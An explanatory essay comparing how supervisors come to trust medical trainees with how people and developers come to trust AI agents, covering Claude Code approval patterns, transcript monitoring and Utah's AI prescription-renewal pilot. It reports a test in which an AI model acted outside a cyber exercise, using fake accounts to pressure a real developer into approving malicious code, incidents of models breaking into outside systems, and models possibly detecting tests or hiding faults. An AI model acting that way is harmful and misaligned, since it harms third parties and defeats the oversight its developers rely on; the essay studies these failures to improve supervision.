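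It may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the review. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

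### First impressions of fluent text

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warns that language models simulate clinical reasoning so fluently that they appear to process information independently. It cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed errors in a model's answers to clinical scenarios.

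Fluency is weaker evidence of competence in a language model than in a trainee. A student usually needs years on the wards before she can present a case like a senior resident, so a polished presentation suggests experience. A language model can write an equally polished account even when it is wrong about the disease.

Abdulnour and colleagues also worry about the supervisor. Doctors who leave complex reasoning to AI may rely on it too much (automation bias), lose skills, never develop some skills at all, or pick up the system's mistakes. Supervising physicians normally know more than their trainees, but a physician who learned medicine with constant help from AI may not know enough to notice when it is wrong.

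The proposed remedy is for clinical teachers to teach, assess and demonstrate critical thinking explicitly. Doctors should learn to identify their assumptions, recognize gaps in their knowledge, and switch from routine to fresh problem solving when a case calls for it. A teacher could, for example, ask a student to commit to a diagnosis before reading the model's. But critical thinking has limits as a safeguard. A student who has never learned the right dose of a drug cannot detect a wrong one by reasoning, so she has to look it up.

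### What users do as they gain experience

Some of the best data on how people come to trust an AI system over time come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in when needed, as an attending does with a resident she knows.

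This looks like grounded trust, but Anthropic notes that some users may have adjusted the settings to suit a preference for independence. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, so the remaining experienced users would be the more trusting ones.

The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that models could already have handled more independence than users gave them. The Decoder reports that the company calls this a "deployment overhang" and cites a METR estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from that period, could complete, half the time, tasks that take a human nearly five hours. Some of the users' caution was probably sensible, since no attending would leave a resident alone with a procedure that went wrong that often.

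Approving each action can also become a formality. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic made automatic checks the default for most plans in August 2026. Its explanation of the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approved 97% of requests. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

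In Anthropic's own tests, the automatic checks matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. Manual review is a low standard, though, if reviewers have stopped reading what they approve. Attendings who had to countersign every paracetamol order would stop reading them too, so a hospital might do better to reserve their review for orders that could kill a patient.

### New versions and many copies

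A user can gain experience with an agent quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But when a new version replaces the one they know, their experience is only indirect evidence about the new one. An attending is in a similar position when judging a new resident by how earlier graduates of the same medical school performed. In effect, each release turns some of the users' grounded trust back into presumptive trust.

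Developers depend on the same inference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe, undetected misalignment is unlikely in new ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Residents also change over a year, but usually gradually.

All copies of a model also share its errors. A resident who misunderstands how to adjust a drug for kidney failure makes the mistake only with her own patients, whereas a model with the same flaw makes it in every copy, for every such patient, until the developer fixes it.

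Shared faults also make second opinions less useful. Suppose a resident's orders contain a serious error 5% of the time, and a colleague who checks them misses one error in five. Then 1% of orders reach the patient with an error. If an AI model writes the orders and a copy of it checks them, the copy may miss nearly all the errors that come from their shared blind spot, leaving the rate close to 5%. Developers often use one AI agent to monitor another, so it matters how different the two are.

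### Replaying a test and reading the logs

Evaluators can run an AI system through the same exercise many times, which gives them evidence that hospitals cannot match for trainees. In a cybersecurity exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

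A single run would have looked clean 79% of the time (34 of 43), and three runs would all have looked clean about half the time. An attending sees each night on call only once, which is like having a single run.

Researchers could also compare Mythos 5 with newer models, which behaved better. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have detected that they were being tested.

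The other advantage is that an agent's transcript can record every command it ran, whereas a hospital chart contains only what people chose to write down. Someone still has to search the right transcripts. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, about 2%, for an AI model to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

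No hospital could reread every decision its residents had made. The company had a complete log, but it noticed the overlooked transcripts only while preparing material for METR, so the log did not by itself prevent the mistake. Logs may also become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

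### Entrusting AI with educational tasks

Some researchers who study trust in trainees have proposed applying the same approach to AI. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues consider tools for medical education, such as software that screens medical school applications or appraises the quality of feedback. They would treat each task as an entrustable professional activity (EPA) and decide how far to trust a given tool with it.

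One proposal bases the decision to trust an AI tool on three qualities adapted from Mayer: ability (performing the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty), and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). It also includes an entrustment scale made for AI, to set how large a role a tool should have in each task.

Screening applications shows why the task matters. A school could let the software sort applications while staff still read every one, recommend rejections for staff to confirm, or reject applicants alone. At the last stage, the school wouldn't see how wrongly rejected applicants would have done, so it would have to keep reading a random sample of rejected applications to find the software's mistakes.

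The proposal is a framework, so it cannot show that schools using it would make better decisions. It also considerably changes the meaning of benevolence, from a trainee's goodwill toward the patient to software's alignment with ethical principles, which people can judge only from what the software does. Its three qualities do not include discernment of limitations, although a tool that reports its uncertainty honestly would partly satisfy integrity. The omission matters for a tool working alone, because staff will review a difficult application only if the tool passes it on.

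### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried graded permission with real patients. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the state began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs used for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system asks patients about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database to confirm that they have a valid prescription. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it transfers requests that need more attention to a doctor who works for the company.

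Healthesystems describes three phases in the contract. The last column adds a rough equivalent for a resident.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review | Comparable resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | An attending countersigns every order |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | An attending reads all the charts the next morning |
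| 3 | All others until the contract ends | Monthly review | An attending audits charts from time to time |

Sources disagree about the first threshold. Fortune (2026) reports that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then 10% of later interactions. If the threshold were instead 250 patients in total, physicians would review on average one or two renewals per drug before the system could act alone, and might never see some drugs.

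Even 250 good results for one kind of drug would be limited evidence about rare dangers. If the system made a dangerous renewal once in 1,000 requests, the chance of seeing none in 250 cases would be about 78% (0.999^250). After all 1,250 cases in the first two phases, the chance of seeing none would still be 29%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget adds that the system escalated the other 28% of cases to a physician. So in about six or seven of every 100 cases, the system recommended a renewal that a physician did not endorse. In phase two, those prescriptions would have reached the pharmacy before anyone objected. This is not a rate of dangerous errors, because some physicians may only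 have wanted more information first.

The 91% could also make the system look better than it is. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and people who see a recommendation first tend to go along with it, as the analysts did in Anthropic's randomized trial. Physicians could instead decide some of the cases before seeing the system's recommendation. Utah's AI office has begun an independent review.

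The system escalates cases often, but the overall rate doesn't show whether it escalates the right ones. A useful test would be to compare how often physicians refuse a renewal in escalated cases and in the rest. If the rates were similar, the escalations would be as uninformative as the concerns of a trainee who worries about every patient equally.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the AI prescribing pilot. The AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation and that the system is not allowed to handle controlled substances, change treatment or start new prescriptions (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*). In a letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

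Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hoped to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk situations. Renewing a drug mostly requires checking that another clinician's decision still holds, while starting an antibiotic requires judging what is wrong with the patient. A good record of renewals would therefore be weak evidence that the system can start antibiotics well. By October 2026, Utah's wider program included pilots by four companies. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

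### How far the medical analogy holds

The analogy with medical trainees is most useful for designing a procedure. Utah's phases, like the five levels of supervision, allow independence in one kind of work after people have checked some of that work, and they keep a physician available for hard cases. Such a procedure doesn't depend on settling whether software can deserve trust. It also separates confidence in a system from the danger of a task, which the METR review shows people can easily confuse.

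A resident who invents a blood result risks dismissal and perhaps the right to practice, and she knows this even when nobody is checking. An AI system has no license or reputation of its own to protect, and the penalties fall on the people behind it. Drug Topics (2026) reports that in Utah, a Doctronic physician remains the named prescriber even in the later phases, when the system decides alone. That physician may have to answer for a renewal without having seen the case, whereas an attending who leaves a resident alone has at least chosen to do so.

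Utah has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. A company can still lose money and customers, but unlike a resident's supervisor, it gains from removing physicians' review.

The threat of punishment is arguably a crude safeguard, because some residents hide mistakes out of fear for their careers. Developers can change an AI system's behavior directly, and a successful correction can be applied to every copy at once. But they have to know about the fault first, and the Google training run described earlier shows that a correction can hide a fault instead of removing it.

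Comparing AI systems to trainees also stretches the meaning of trust. In their earlier work on trainees, Gin and colleagues distinguished trust from a bet because supervisor and trainee have obligations to each other. Someone who relies on an AI system is arguably closer to a bettor, because the obligations are between that person and the developer. This may make little difference to how permissions are set, but a user who thinks of the agent as a loyal junior colleague may check it less than its record warrants.

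Supervisors accept some risk with trainees because trainees need practice to become independent doctors. That reason does not apply to software, so lower costs or better access to care must justify its independence. Giving software routine, low-risk tasks may also leave trainees with less of the work that supervisors usually first let them do alone. Abdulnour and colleagues fear that doctors who hand too much to AI will never acquire some essential skills.
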